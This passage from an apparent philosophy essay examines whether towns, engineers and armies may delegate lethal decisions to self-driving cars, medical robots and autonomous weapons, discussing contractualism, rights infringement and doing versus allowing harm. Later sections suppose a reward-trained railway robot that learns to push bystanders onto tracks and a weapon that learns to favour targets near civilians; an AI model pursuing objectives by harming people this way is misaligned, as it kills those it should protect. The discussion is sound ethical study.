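Their other argument is more relevant to the town, because it concerns policies whose victims nobody can identify in advance. Three unconscious patients, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, have a rare disease and are connected to a medical robot. Their blood types are A, B and AB. The disease will progress to the same stage in all three patients, and that stage is equally likely to be A, B or AB. Each stage is harmless to the patient with the matching blood type and kills the other two. A drug reverses the effect, so that the matching patient dies and the other two recover. The robot must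 give the drug to all three patients or to none.

In Case One, a human operator knows which stage the disease has reached. If it is the A stage, giving the drug would save Bianca and Annabelle but kill Ali, who would otherwise be fine. Most people would object to giving it.

In Case Two, the disease has progressed, but the operator does not know to which stage. Each patient has a 2/3 chance of dying without the drug and a 1/3 chance with it. Giving the drug now seems permissible.

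In Case Three, the disease has not progressed yet, and someone must irreversibly choose whether to program the robot to give the drug later. The programmer doesn't know who is going to die, though this will be known by the time the robot acts. Programming the robot to give the drug lowers each patient's risk from 2/3 to 1/3, just as in Case Two. If programming the robot this way is permissible and giving the drug in Case One is not, the Reduction to Acts Thesis is false.

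Case Four is meant to persuade anyone who still has doubts about Case Two. The situation is the same, except that there are three separate drugs, each of which affects only one patient. Ali's drug lowers his risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3. A surgeon could surely operate on an unconscious cancer patient with those odds, even though the operation might kill him, so it is permissible to give Ali his drug. The same is true of Bianca's drug and Annabelle's. But giving all three drugs has the same effect as giving the single drug in Case Two, so giving the single drug must be permissible too.

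Some would treat Cases Two and Three differently. In Case Two, it is already settled whom the drug would kill, and the 1/3 risk only reflects the operator's ignorance. Steuwer argues in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* that a person's complaint should be discounted for objective risk but not for mere ignorance. On this view, the programmer in Case Three has a better justification than the operator in Case Two, because nothing has yet determined who will die.

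The difference could matter on real roads. Suppose that the cars' software cannot recognise recumbent bicycles, which are low to the ground, and only one woman in town rides one. If the council knows nothing about the fault, it may sincerely tell her that her risk is 1 in 25,000, even though her actual risk has been much higher from the start.

### What the council would do if it knew the names

The operator in Case Two could also reason, "Whichever stage the disease has reached, I would refuse to give the drug if I knew the stage, so I should refuse now." This reasoning relies on the Principle of Full Information. Under this principle, if someone knows she would rightly rank two options the same way whatever the facts turned out to be, she should rank them that way now.

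*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) defends the principle with a case about two children who are going blind. One medicine would leave both with considerably impaired vision, valued at 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The other would give one child full sight and leave the other severely impaired, at 0.65, with each child equally likely to get full sight. The riskier medicine has a higher expected value for each child (0.825). But a benefactor who knew which child would lose out would choose the safer medicine for that child's sake, whichever child it was. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that a benefactor who doesn't know should also choose the safer medicine.

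Francis and Karhu reply that the principle conflicts with common sense. Most people think it is more important to prevent one death than millions of headaches. But delivering aspirin puts more lorries on the road, which is bound to kill a few people. If we had full information, we would see particular people dying so that others could be rid of their headaches. The principle would then require us to stop the deliveries, but hardly anyone believes we should.

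The Principle of Full Information threatens the case for self-driving cars less than the case for the medical robot. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve set aside cases that involve imposing harm, and their argument relies on giving extra weight to whoever ends up worst off. Under either system, the worst-off people in the town are those who die, and fewer die with the cars. If the council had a complete list of names in January, it would see 90 people whom the cars would save and 30 whom they would kill. Full information would count against the cars only if introducing them would be wrong even with that list, perhaps because the council would be killing the 30, whereas without the cars it would only be failing to save the 90. That objection comes from a constraint on killing, and the principle adds only that not knowing the names is no excuse.

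Ex post contractualism similarly gives no special reason to prefer human drivers. It is often accused of forbidding too much, a worry that Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, illustrates with air travel. Over many years, debris from aeroplanes will almost certainly injure somebody on the ground, and no passenger's interest in flying is as important as avoiding a severe injury. So, judged by its expected outcome, air travel seems to be wrong. But when a town decides whether to adopt self-driving cars, it isn't weighing deaths against convenience. People will die either way, and each victim has an equally serious complaint. Ex post contractualists therefore need some way to choose between equally strong complaints, such as counting them.

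But they may have a reason to distinguish between policies with the same expected number of deaths. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* argues that contractualists should give priority to positions they know someone will occupy over positions that may turn out to be empty. The cars are almost certain to kill someone in the town each year. A rare software fault with a 1 per cent chance of killing 4,000 people has the same expected toll of 40, but it will probably kill no one.

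### Justifying every step

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, sets a different limit on ex ante justification, which he calls the Decomposition Test. It applies to procedures with several stages, each involving an action by a person or by a machine standing in for a person. Under the test, adopting such a procedure is permissible only if the action at every stage is justifiable to each person at the time it is taken.

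Frick's example is Automatic Experiment. A hundred children have paraplegia. A doctor can start a machine that picks ten of them by a fair lottery, performs lethal experiments on them, and uses the results to cure the other 90. Assume that a 90 per cent chance of a cure and a 10 per cent chance of death is better for each child than certain paraplegia. Frick thinks it would still be wrong to start the machine, though it would be permissible to give all the children a risky pill with the same odds. The difference is that the machine kills ten children after the lottery has identified them. Nobody could justify that to them at the time, and Frick thinks it doesn't matter that a machine does the killing.

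Francis and Karhu respond that a machine is not a moral agent, so once the doctor has started it, there is no further action to justify. Whether moral constraints can apply to machines is a separate question. They also describe a variation, Postmortem Experiment, in which the doctor presses a button that immediately kills ten children at random, then experiments on their bodies. None of the children objects to this use of their bodies. Pressing the button is in each child's interest beforehand, and the later experiments harm nobody, so the procedure passes the Decomposition Test. But if Automatic Experiment is wrong, Postmortem Experiment seems wrong too. Francis and Karhu conclude that there is something especially wrong about killing children to use their bodies, and that the test isn't needed to explain either case.

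This removes the main support for the test but doesn't refute it. Under the test, a procedure is permissible *only if* it can be justified at every stage, so a procedure could pass and still be wrong for some other reason. Frick could say that Automatic Experiment is wrong for two reasons and Postmortem Experiment for one. He could also point to the medical robot in Case Three, which doesn't use anyone's body but still kills an identified patient who would otherwise have lived.

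If the test is right, it matters how the town's cars kill people. A car that brakes as hard as it can and still hits someone resembles the risky pill, because it has not sacrificed him for anybody else. A car that swerves into one pedestrian to avoid hitting two resembles Automatic Experiment. The figure of 40 deaths a year doesn't show how many are of each kind. Much of the benefit of self-driving cars could come from things such as avoiding drowsy driving and braking early, which involve no choice of victims. The town could accept that benefit and still forbid its cars to swerve into bystanders, though more people might die as a result.

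Programmers can't dismiss the second kind of crash as too rare to matter. Talbot and colleagues suggested that programmers might often ignore constraints because any given car is very unlikely to face a conflict between respecting rights and producing the best outcome. But Francis and Karhu point out that companies program whole fleets. If each car has a 0.01 per cent chance of facing such a conflict, the chance that none of 100,000 cars ever does is about 0.0045 per cent.

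### If someone can still stop the machine

On Francis and Karhu's view, it is right to program the medical robot to give the drug, but wrong to give the drug once the victim is known. This seems to imply that someone should program the robot and later stop it, which they agree would be irrational.

They suggest two solutions. One is to restrict their claim to machines that nobody can override later. If a programmer knows she will stop the robot, she has no reason to program it to give the drug.

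We can also compare the program to a fair lottery. Suppose that ten people could each get ten units of some resource, or eight of them could get twelve units and two could get five. The unequal division gives each person more on average, so it might be reasonable to choose it and draw lots for the shares. After the draw, someone could still divide the resource equally, but it seems right to respect the result. Similarly, if the program was justifiable to everyone beforehand, that might make it permissible not to interfere later.

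The lottery analogy is more convincing for sharing out goods than for deciding who dies. If a hospital drew lots to decide which healthy patient to kill for organs, few people would think a fair draw justified the killing.

Restricting the claim to machines that nobody can stop avoids this problem, but it fits badly with common safety measures, such as letting a person abort an attack. Suppose a commander sees that a drone is about to kill an identified civilian to prevent more deaths elsewhere, and she can abort the attack. Francis and Karhu's restricted claim does not justify letting it continue. They also note that the reasons for programming a machine in a certain way are reasons to prevent later interference. The commander would then have some reason to remove the abort button, although Francis and Karhu add that practical considerations may count against preventing interference.

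### Ambulances and organs

Some policies that lower everyone's risk seem plainly wrong. Francis and Karhu mention two examples. One comes from the philosophers Mogensen and MacAskill, who imagine a community that installs automatic brakes in its ambulances. The brakes prevent an ambulance from stopping for a pedestrian when stopping would result in the deaths of two or more patients on board. Everyone might need an ambulance one day, so the system could improve everyone's chance of survival. But Mogensen and MacAskill find it intuitively wrong.

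The other example, from Hübner and White, is a machine that kills healthy people and uses their organs to save several others. Suppose 60 people in the town die each year for lack of an organ, and a machine could save them all by killing 12 residents at random. If everyone is equally likely to need an organ, each resident's risk of dying for lack of one or being killed by the machine would fall from 60 in a million to 12 in a million. That is an 80 per cent reduction, compared with 60 per cent for the cars. If lowering everyone's risk were enough, the town would have a stronger case for the organ machine than for self-driving cars.

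Francis and Karhu claim only that being in everyone's ex ante interest gives an action *some* justification. They take no position on whether it always makes the action permissible. Their claim is plausible, and it is all they need against the Reduction to Acts Thesis, but it does not support the premise that lowering a person's risk is enough to justify a policy to her. Defenders of delegation can say that lower risk counts in favour of a policy, but they still have to show that nothing more important counts against it.

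They could try to exclude only the organ machine, because it uses people as a means. The ambulance is harder to exclude on that basis, since hitting the pedestrian does not help the patients, who would be just as well off if the road were empty. The ambulance is also much closer to what a self-driving car might do. If it is wrong to let an ambulance drive through one pedestrian to save several patients, it is hard to see why a car may do the same for several passengers.

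### Fifty thousand cyclists

So far, everyone in the town has benefited equally. Now suppose 50,000 residents are cyclists. With human drivers, they have the same risk as everyone else, and five of them die each year. The self-driving cars are excellent at avoiding other cars but worse than people at predicting what a bicycle will do, so deaths among cyclists rise to eight.

| | Residents | Yearly deaths, human driving | Yearly deaths, self-driving cars | Risk, human driving | Risk, self-driving cars |
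|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists | 50,000 | 5 | 8 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 6,250 |
| Everyone else | 950,000 | 95 | 32 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 29,700 |
| Whole town | 1,000,000 | 100 | 40 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 25,000 |

The totals are the same as before, so the original harm-reduction argument applies unchanged. But the council can no longer tell every resident that the cars are in their interest, because the cars raise each cyclist's risk by 60 per cent. This is Lenman's policy F, and the cars fail Simpson and Müller's requirement that a new technology must not increase the risk to the people it endangers.

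A real town might not notice if its self-driving cars protected some road users at the expense of others. Suryana et al. (2026) point out that current safety benchmarks for these cars concentrate on situations in which everyone benefits from the car's behaviour, such as avoiding a collision. Those tests would not reveal the unequal protection. To detect it, the council would need separate crash rates for cyclists, pedestrians and passengers.

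If the council did find out, it might tell the cyclists that they could just as easily have been drivers. Someone who didn't know whether she would be a cyclist would choose the cars, because her overall risk would fall to 1 in 25,000. But the cyclists and the council do know. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reject this kind of appeal to imagined ignorance because it ignores the separateness of persons. In effect, the appeal brings back the reliance on total harm that the ex ante argument was supposed to avoid.

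The council could instead compare individual claims. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* describes ex ante contractualists as wanting to satisfy the strongest claim, based on each person's expected gains and losses. The cars increase each cyclist's yearly risk by 6 in 100,000 and reduce everyone else's by about 6.6 in 100,000. Other residents therefore have a slightly stronger claim, so ex ante contractualists would favor the cars. If nine cyclists died instead of eight, each cyclist's risk would rise by 8 in 100,000, and they would oppose the cars.

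It seems odd that one more death should reverse the verdict when the cars would still save about 60 lives a year. The comparison also treats imposing a new risk as no worse than leaving an old one in place, which many non-consequentialists would deny. Rüger thinks ex ante contractualism has unacceptable implications in general and recommends an ex post approach instead.

Paying the cyclists might help. Endörfer discusses cases like this one, in which a policy has expected winners and losers from the beginning. In one, Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm when debris falls from an aeroplane. Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualism can explain why Jeb should receive compensation for the small risk he faced, but not for the loss of his arm.

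If the town's council valued a life at $5 million, the additional risk to each cyclist would be worth $300 a year. The council could pay each cyclist $300 in January and consider the matter settled. If a car then killed a cyclist in June, her family would be entitled to nothing more. Endörfer finds this callous and thinks people who suffer foreseeable harm are owed compensation for the harm itself. On this view, the council would have to pay the families of all eight cyclists, since nobody could tell which of them would have survived with human drivers.

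Besides compensating people who bear the risk, the council could move it to others. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, argues that risk should fall on the people responsible for creating it. In one example, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can hit them or steer onto the footpath and hit Sven, who is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks she must not steer towards Sven, even though that would endanger one person instead of three, because the students' recklessness has made them liable to the harm. If the three were marathon runners who had followed a misleading sign, they would not be liable, and she should steer towards the one person.

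Kauppinen applies the same reasoning to people who use self-driving cars. Even a careful user knows that her car might endanger someone, so she is slightly liable if it does, while a person sunbathing in a nearby park is not liable at all. If a crash will kill one of them, programmers should therefore make the car favour the sunbather. Since the user is only slightly liable, he suggests that the car could choose at random, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of endangering the user and a 1/5 chance of endangering the sunbather.

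Cyclists are not quite like sunbathers, because they choose to use the road. But a bicycle is much less dangerous to others than a car, so on Kauppinen's view it would be hard to justify making cyclists less safe for the benefit of passengers. Suppose the engineers could reprogram the cars to give bicycles more room, but this would cause more collisions between cars. Deaths among cyclists would fall to four a year, and deaths among everyone else would rise from 32 to 40. Both groups would then be safer than they were with human drivers, and the council could again justify the cars to each resident. But 44 people would die each year instead of 40, and anyone who insists on a justification to each person has to accept those four additional deaths.

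Kauppinen also warns that automation would "not necessarily save the right lives", because cars cannot tell reckless students from misdirected runners. He thinks people are fairly good at such judgements, and suggests that human drivers might have to take over in crowded areas, even if this led to more accidents. A driver with half a second to react probably could not make much use of this ability. Kauppinen still accepts that self-driving cars may be justified, despite this moral drawback, if such situations are rare enough and the benefits large enough.

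If the engineers could not make the cars safer for cyclists, the council could offer cyclists compensation, but it would have to admit to them that it was increasing their risk for the sake of other people. Its remaining defence would be a lesser-evil justification, which depends on how many lives must be saved to justify infringing a cyclist's rights.

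## Can a machine violate anyone's rights?

The council needs a lesser-evil justification only if the cars infringe somebody's rights, and it is not obvious that they can. Suppose that Martin, who was walking home, is one of the 30 people who die only because of the self-driving cars. He had a right that others not kill him, and he had done nothing to lose it. That right gives other people a duty not to kill him. On the usual view, someone violates the right by breaching that duty, but the car has no duties.

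Eggert calls this puzzle Agency Without Duties. People who can act independently normally also have duties. Animals and young children have no duty to respect other people's rights because they can't recognise those rights and act accordingly, but nobody regards them as fully autonomous either. A self-driving car, however, acts independently in traffic without understanding Martin's rights.

Written out as an argument, the puzzle looks like this:

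1. An infringement requires someone or something to act against a duty.
2. Machines have no duties.
3. Machines sometimes kill people although no human has acted against a duty.
4. So machines sometimes kill people without any infringement of the victims' rights.

The conclusion matters even for killings that seem fully justified. A bystander who diverts the trolley onto the workman needs a justification because she acts against a duty she owes him. If nobody acted against a duty to Martin, nobody needs a justification.

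### The people behind the car

The simplest response is to deny the third premise. The engineers who designed the car, the company that sold it and the council that allowed it onto the road all have duties. A man who lets a tiger loose in a park can violate people's rights even though the tiger can't. Similarly, if the engineers knew that their software could not recognise recumbent bicycles and released it anyway, they wronged the woman who rides one.

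Eggert accepts that this will often be the right answer. She thinks it may fail when a system acts so independently that nobody can trace the harm back to a human breach of duty. Software can follow set rules and still be hard to predict or control. The town looks like such a case, because its engineers were careful and its regulator did the tests.

Whether they breached a duty, though, depends on what they owed Martin. If they owed him reasonable care, they met that duty. If they owed him a duty not to kill him, they may have breached it when their car hit him, even though they are not to blame.

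The same problem arises with human drivers. Quong's view of prudent driving suggests that a careful driver who loses control does not infringe the right of the pedestrian she kills. But self-driving cars make the problem more common, since it arises for 30 of the town's yearly deaths with human drivers and for all 40 with self-driving cars. An engineer who wrote part of the braking software two years ago is also much less directly connected to Martin's death than a careful driver at the wheel is to the death she causes.

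### Bad luck, boulders and rulebooks

Eggert considers three other responses for cases where no human breached a duty. The first is to accept the conclusion and say that Martin had bad luck, like someone who dies in a landslide or a shark attack.

Eggert finds this inadequate. Unless the victims have made themselves liable, we presumably want to say that a machine that kills them either violates their rights or justifiably infringes them. She thinks someone killed by a self-driving car is neither unlucky, like a person run over by a trolley that the wind set in motion, nor wronged, like a person run over by a reckless driver.

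By itself, this is mostly an appeal to intuition, which a defender of the bad luck view could reject. But the comparison with natural disasters has a more definite flaw, because nobody arranges landslides, while the council chose to put the cars on Martin's street because other people would benefit. If a shark attacks a swimmer in the sea, that is bad luck, but if a hotel put the shark in its pool, the swimmer has a complaint against the hotel.

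The second response gives up the first premise and holds that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. Thomson defended a view of this kind in *The Realm of Rights*. This view helps explain cases in which the threat is innocent. If the wind blows a man off a cliff and he is about to crush a woman below, many people think she may defend herself, even though he isn't doing anything. Thomson can explain this by saying that he would otherwise violate her right not to be killed by him. Applied to cars, the view would give Martin's family a stronger claim to compensation than the victims of bad luck have.

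McMahan objects that a falling boulder or a charging tiger cannot be subject to a moral constraint, and so cannot violate a right. Most critics of Thomson's view agree with McMahan. Eggert suspects that Thomson's view could work for machines only if philosophers introduced a new category of agent that can violate duties but cannot meaningfully fulfil them.

Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, describes a similar category, distinguishing agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who can also be held accountable for their wrongs. Most adults are both. But Lennie, the mentally impaired farm worker in John Steinbeck's novel *Of Mice and Men*, kills animals and eventually a person without meaning to, and has some idea that he has done something wrong. He seems to have acted wrongly without being fully responsible. Older children may be in the same position. When a child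 punches a classmate, adults who call it wrong mean that she acted wrongly, not just that it would be wrong if she were grown up.

If a car belonged in this category, it could wrong Martin even though nobody could blame it. But Semler argues that an agent can act wrongly only if it can act intentionally and has moral concepts. On Semler's account, existing AI systems lack mental states and so do not act intentionally. They therefore fall outside the category, as do boulders and, unless some animals qualify, tigers.

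Eggert's third response is to build machines that act as though they had duties. She calls it the Moral Room Approach, after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook. Mahi Hardalupas adapted the example so that the rulebook produces moral decisions. Similarly, an autonomous weapon might follow rules that make it behave as though it knew civilians had rights.

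For Eggert, complying with a duty means deliberately doing what morality requires, while knowing what else one could have done. A machine that follows the rulebook does not act for the right reasons, because it lacks moral receptiveness. More basically, acting as if one had a duty is different from having one. If the car departs from its rulebook and kills Martin, it has malfunctioned. Semler points out that when people say a faulty computer is doing the wrong thing, they mean that it isn't working properly.

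A good rulebook would still be worth having, since most pedestrians probably care more about whether a car brakes for them than why. But the rulebook protects them only in the way that good brakes do, and it does not explain what has gone morally wrong when it fails.

### A robot on the footbridge

If machines cannot act wrongly, handing an act to a machine might seem to make the act permissible. Eggert calls this the Problem of Perverting Permissibility and illustrates it with the man on the footbridge.

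Suppose that pushing a man off a bridge to save five others is wrong for agent-centred reasons, perhaps because the person who pushes him intends to use him as a means. A robot has no such intentions, so if it pushes him, what made the act wrong is missing. Eggert then asks whether someone may put the robot on the bridge. It is hard to see what is wrong with that if the robot may push him, but also hard to see how a person who may not push him could be allowed to have a robot do it for her. Francis and Karhu also argue that people may sometimes program machines to do what they may not do themselves, but they rely on everyone's prospects beforehand rather than on the robot's lack of intentions.

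Part of the difficulty comes from the idea that something could be permissible "for" a robot. A landslide that sweeps the man onto the track and stops the trolley does nothing wrong, but it doesn't follow that anyone may start a landslide for that purpose. Someone who puts a robot on the bridge so that it will push people in front of trolleys intends to use those people as a means, just as she would if she pushed them herself. The agent-centred objection therefore applies to her, even though the robot has no intentions.

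This reply works less well if nobody intended the robot to push. Engineers might train a railway safety robot in simulations, rewarding it whenever fewer people die, and it might learn to push bystanders onto the track. The engineers may have been careless, but they did not plan to use anyone's body to stop a trolley. Once they find out what the robot does, they have to decide whether to keep it in service, and the agent-centred objection may apply again. Until then, the objection does not protect the man on the bridge.

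Eggert suggests concentrating instead on patient-centred reasons, which are based on the victim's claims. For example, weapons could follow the rule "never kill civilians". Patient-centred reasons apply whether a person or a machine pushes the man. But Eggert also thinks that at least part of what is wrong with using people is agent-centred. If she is right, a rule based on the victim's claims would leave that part out.

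Some philosophers doubt that we can learn much about machines from the footbridge case. *Of Trolleys and Self-Driving Cars* (2023) defends the pessimistic view that people's differing reactions to trolley cases do not track morally relevant differences. If so, machine ethicists should give those reactions less weight and rely on more general moral judgements. Paulo (2023), however, argues in *The Trolley Problem in the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that both the footbridge and the original trolley case can inform judgements about some crash dilemmas. The pessimistic view would weaken Eggert's example more than the problem she raises. Someone who distrusts all reactions to the footbridge might still accept the general principle that people may not use one another as tools, and would then have to decide whether it applies to robots.

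### Should robots do the wrong thing?

Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue in *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing* (2017) that autonomous machines are not agents. Woollard explains in *The New Trolley Problem* (2023) that they place events on a continuum from people's intentional acts to earthquakes, and put autonomous machines nearer the earthquakes. They argue that an agent must act intentionally, which means acting for a reason. Acting for a reason requires a belief, a desire or some similar attitude, and these attitudes require consciousness, which they argue machines will not have in the near future.

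The claim about consciousness is controversial. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that an entity could act, possess moral concepts and respond to moral reasons without being conscious. If so, a future machine might be able to wrong people. But Semler also denies that existing machines are agents, so the disagreement makes little difference to the case of the cars in the town.

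Talbot, Jenkins and Purves conclude that a machine cannot deserve praise or blame, and that the only moral claims that apply to it are about how good or bad its effects are. On their view, the best state of the world is therefore one in which machines act like maximising consequentialists. In Transplant, a robot surgeon of this kind would kill the healthy patient.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because Talbot, Jenkins and Purves are describing which behaviour would be best, and they don't think it immediately follows that people should build such robots. It would also be best, in the same sense, if lightning struck only where it did the most good, but anyone who could aim the lightning would still need to justify aiming it at a particular person. A programmer likewise has the duty that the robot lacks. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves find it hard to see why designing and deploying a machine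 that will kill a woman called Agatha would be less wrong than killing her directly.

They also argue that building a consequentialist robot can be permissible under certain kinds of uncertainty, even if constraints are real. But as Woollard observes, their discussion concerns people who deliberately program a machine to violate rights, and it is unclear what they would conclude about people who only fail to prevent it from doing so. The engineers whose robot taught itself to push people belong to the second group. To judge them, we need to know whether they did harm through the robot or allowed the robot to cause it.

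### Doing and allowing harm

Most people think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. In one of Woollard's examples, a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who is driving to hospital and will die if anything delays him. A boulder blocks the road, and he can clear it in time only by pushing it down a slope, where it will crush a trapped man called Victor. In a second version, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it by driving into its path, but the delay would kill him. One of the two men will die in either case, yet it seems wrong for Bob to push the boulder and permissible for him to drive on.

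Woollard explains the difference by what it takes for something to belong to a person. A laptop is not really mine if other people may use it whenever they like, or if I have to type out strangers' documents on it whenever that would help them more than it would burden me. For my laptop or my body to belong to me, I need protection both from people who would damage it and from demands that I use it for everyone else's benefit. The first protection is a constraint on doing harm and the second is a permission to allow it, though neither is absolute.

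The constraint exists for the sake of the potential victim, and self-driving cars do not change anything about him. Martin's body belonged to him whether a driver or a computer was steering. But the constraint normally protects people from other agents, not from natural forces like rain or lightning. Woollard asks whether it should cover a self-driving car, which is not quite an agent or a natural force.

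In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, Woollard answers with a case adapted from Frances Kamm. A self-driving car is taking an injured passenger to hospital down a road too narrow to swerve on, and a pedestrian is trapped in front of it. If the car stops, the passenger will die, and if it drives on, it will kill the pedestrian. It seems clear that the car should have to stop, just as a human driver would. Woollard thinks the best explanation is that driving on would count as doing harm, and that the pedestrian has protection against it.

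The same number of people die either way, so someone who only counts deaths has no reason to prefer either outcome. To explain why the car must stop, they would have to appeal to further effects, such as people becoming afraid to walk anywhere if cars sometimes drove over pedestrians on purpose. That fear is a good reason to make cars stop. But it seems the car must still stop on a remote road where nobody ever learns what happened, which suggests that the pedestrian's own claim is at least part of the reason. The case supports a constraint on self-driving cars but does not show how strong it is, so it leaves open what the car should do with five dying passengers on board.

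### Doing harm through a car

Woollard's view does not require the car to be an agent. People can do harm through objects, sometimes without moving. If a car skids towards a pedestrian and the driver is too frightened to swerve, we still say that she hit him, treating the car as an extension of her body.

Warren Quinn tried to say when failing to act counts as doing harm rather than merely allowing it. In his example, a train is carrying its passenger to rescue five people, and a man is trapped on the track ahead. The passenger could stop the train, but the five would then die. Quinn thinks that if she deliberately lets it continue, she does harm, because she controls the train and wants it to go on.

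Woollard doubts that control and intention are the right test. Someone who sees a log rolling towards his enemy, and could easily block it but is happy to let it hurt him, has both control and intention. He may well be acting wrongly, but he is allowing harm rather than doing it. The frightened driver, however, does harm without intending it. The right test seems to be how closely we identify a person with the object, and a century of practice has settled that for ordinary cars.

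Nobody has quite the same relationship to a self-driving car. The owner may be asleep in the back and the engineers in another city. Woollard thinks existing concepts may not determine who, if anyone, does what the car does, so society may have to settle the question by adopting a convention. The convention could identify the car with its owner or manufacturer, who would then count as doing harm when the car does. Or it could treat the car as if it were an agent, so that the constraint applies directly to its behaviour.

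Woollard defends the idea that a convention could affect whether someone has been wronged, odd as that may seem. The rules for ordinary cars, Woollard argues, are probably conventional in part, and no one thinks this makes them mistaken. Extending the constraint to self-driving cars would not lead to absurd results. A right against rain clouds would be meaningless because nobody can make a cloud respect it, but people can build cars that respect the constraint.

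Treating the car itself as an agent is harder to defend. Seumas Miller argues that institutional duties often depend on moral ones, so if robots are not moral agents, that is a barrier to giving them institutional duties. On this view, a law stating that cars owe pedestrians a duty of care would not give the cars any duty. Identifying the car with people or companies avoids this problem. Christian List, whose view Woollard also discusses, thinks that machines could become responsible agents in the way that companies are. But a company can act on moral reasons because people in it understand them, and the town's cars have nothing comparable.

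Machines also differ from people in what they may allow to happen. Woollard discusses a case from Geoff Keeling in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. A self-driving car could brake and let him hit the crowd, killing several people, or drive into him, killing him but saving the crowd. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require the car to intervene. Woollard rejects this reason. A human driver could object to having to kill the motorcyclist, even if doing so were permissible, but an empty car has no body or life of its own to protect. Legislators could therefore require empty cars to prevent harm when they could not fairly require it of a person, unless a constraint on harming the motorcyclist rules it out.

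If the car has a passenger, its intervention may put her at risk. The car would be carrying her into danger for other people's benefit without her having to do anything, so this is not a demand for sacrifice in the usual sense. Her permission to stay out of danger now limits what the car may do to her. So it would be a mistake to program cars simply to copy what a good driver would do.

### What was the bomb for?

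Intention raises a similar problem. Eggert compares two bomber pilots. One bombs an unjust enemy's weapons factory, foreseeing that some nearby civilians will die. The other kills civilians deliberately, to demoralise the enemy. Many people think the second pilot acts worse, even if the same number of civilians die.

Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a factory and kills civilians nearby. If it was aiming at the factory and calculated that the deaths were a proportionate side effect, killing them might be justified as the lesser evil. If it malfunctioned, or if a hacker made it attack civilians and it hit the factory by accident, killing them was wrong. The damage looks the same either way, and Eggert points out that the people assessing the attack may be unable to find out which happened, because the software's decisions may not be transparent enough to explain. It is also unclear whether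 a machine has intentions at all, though it might have objectives.

A machine's objectives can differ from what any human intended. For instance, an army might train a weapon to choose the strikes most likely to make the enemy surrender. If governments in the training data surrendered sooner when civilians died, the weapon may start to favour targets near housing. It would then be bombing civilians because their deaths help bring about surrender, even though no officer has decided to terrorise anyone and the weapon has no malice.

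Investigators could detect some of this without settling whether machines have intentions. They could rerun the weapon's decision in a simulation with the civilians removed. They would expect the weapon to still attack if its objective was to destroy the factory, but not if its plan relied on the civilians' deaths. The test requires an accurate copy of the software and its inputs, and would be less informative if the weapon had several objectives. But it replaces a question about the machine's state of mind with one the victims would also want answered, which is whether the plan needed them. An army that ran such tests before deployment, found that the weapon depended on civilian deaths and used it anyway could hardly claim to be like the first pilot.

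### If nobody is wronged

Eggert suggests that philosophers might need a third category alongside doing and allowing harm, which she calls "autonomising". It would carry the moral weight of doing harm, while recognising the difference between what people do and what merely happens. The term describes the council's position well, since the council neither drives into Martin nor just stands by. But Eggert doesn't develop the idea far enough to say what follows from it. If autonomising a death is as hard to justify as causing it directly, the council is in much the same position as someone who kills 30 people to save 90. If it is closer to allowing a death, the cars are much easier to defend.

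The case for delegation depends heavily on which of these accounts is correct. The table shows how many of the town's road deaths involve an infringement of the victim's rights under each of four assumptions. We assume that a careful driver killed the victim in each of the 30 deaths under human driving that are nobody's fault.

| An infringement occurs when | Human driving | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
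| A person kills by failing to take reasonable care | 70 | 0 |
| A person kills, carefully or not, but not through a machine that decides for itself | 100 | 0 |
| A person kills, carefully or not, either directly or through such a machine | 100 | 40 |
| Anything kills, even if it is not an agent | 100 | 40 |

The number falls on every assumption, but the two assumptions that reduce it to zero are especially important to people who believe in constraints. Their objection to the cars requires that someone's rights be infringed. If no one's are, they have no rights-based objection, and the amount of harm may decide the matter.

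That makes delegation suspiciously easy to defend. On the second assumption, the cars would infringe no one's rights even if they killed 100 or 200 people a year. A town could replace its drivers with equally dangerous machines and eliminate every wrongful road death without saving any lives. An army whose soldiers often shot civilians unlawfully could eliminate wrongful shootings by sending robots that shot just as many, though civilians would be no safer.

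The first assumption is less vulnerable, because a council that allowed cars to kill 200 people a year would not be taking reasonable care. But it still means that Martin's death infringed none of his rights if everyone followed sensible procedures. Semler draws the opposite conclusion from the idea that machines only behave and never act, arguing that delegating a moral decision is wrong because it turns what should be an action into mere behaviour.

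The third assumption seems the most plausible. It explains why the car on the way to hospital has to stop, and it prevents people from escaping their duties by acting through machines, without implying that boulders violate rights. It also means that even a blameless driver, engineer or council can infringe someone's right, which those who agree with Quong about prudent driving will think too strict. But an infringement is not always a violation, so we can accept that the council infringed Martin's right without accusing it of murder. The council still cannot put his death down to bad luck, and has to show that the lives the cars save are enough to justify it.

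## Is it wrong to entrust such decisions to something that cannot grasp moral reasons?

Even if the council can show that the cars save enough lives to justify infringing Martin's right, someone could still object that the council let a machine with no grasp of why harming anyone matters decide whom to harm. Eggert thinks this lack of moral receptiveness is a reason against delegation even when the machine's decisions turn out well.

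### Seeing, reasoning and caring

Moral receptiveness has three components: perception, reasoning and care. Perceiving a moral feature takes more than reacting to it. Semler gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that avoids hurting people by steering around them, but steers around furniture in exactly the same way.

Moral reasoning includes noticing that two values conflict, weighing them and justifying the trade-off, even in an unfamiliar situation. Most people can say something sensible about whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley the first time they hear the case. Eggert doubts that engineers could program a machine to recognize the difference between pushing him and diverting the trolley, or that a machine could learn it from examples.

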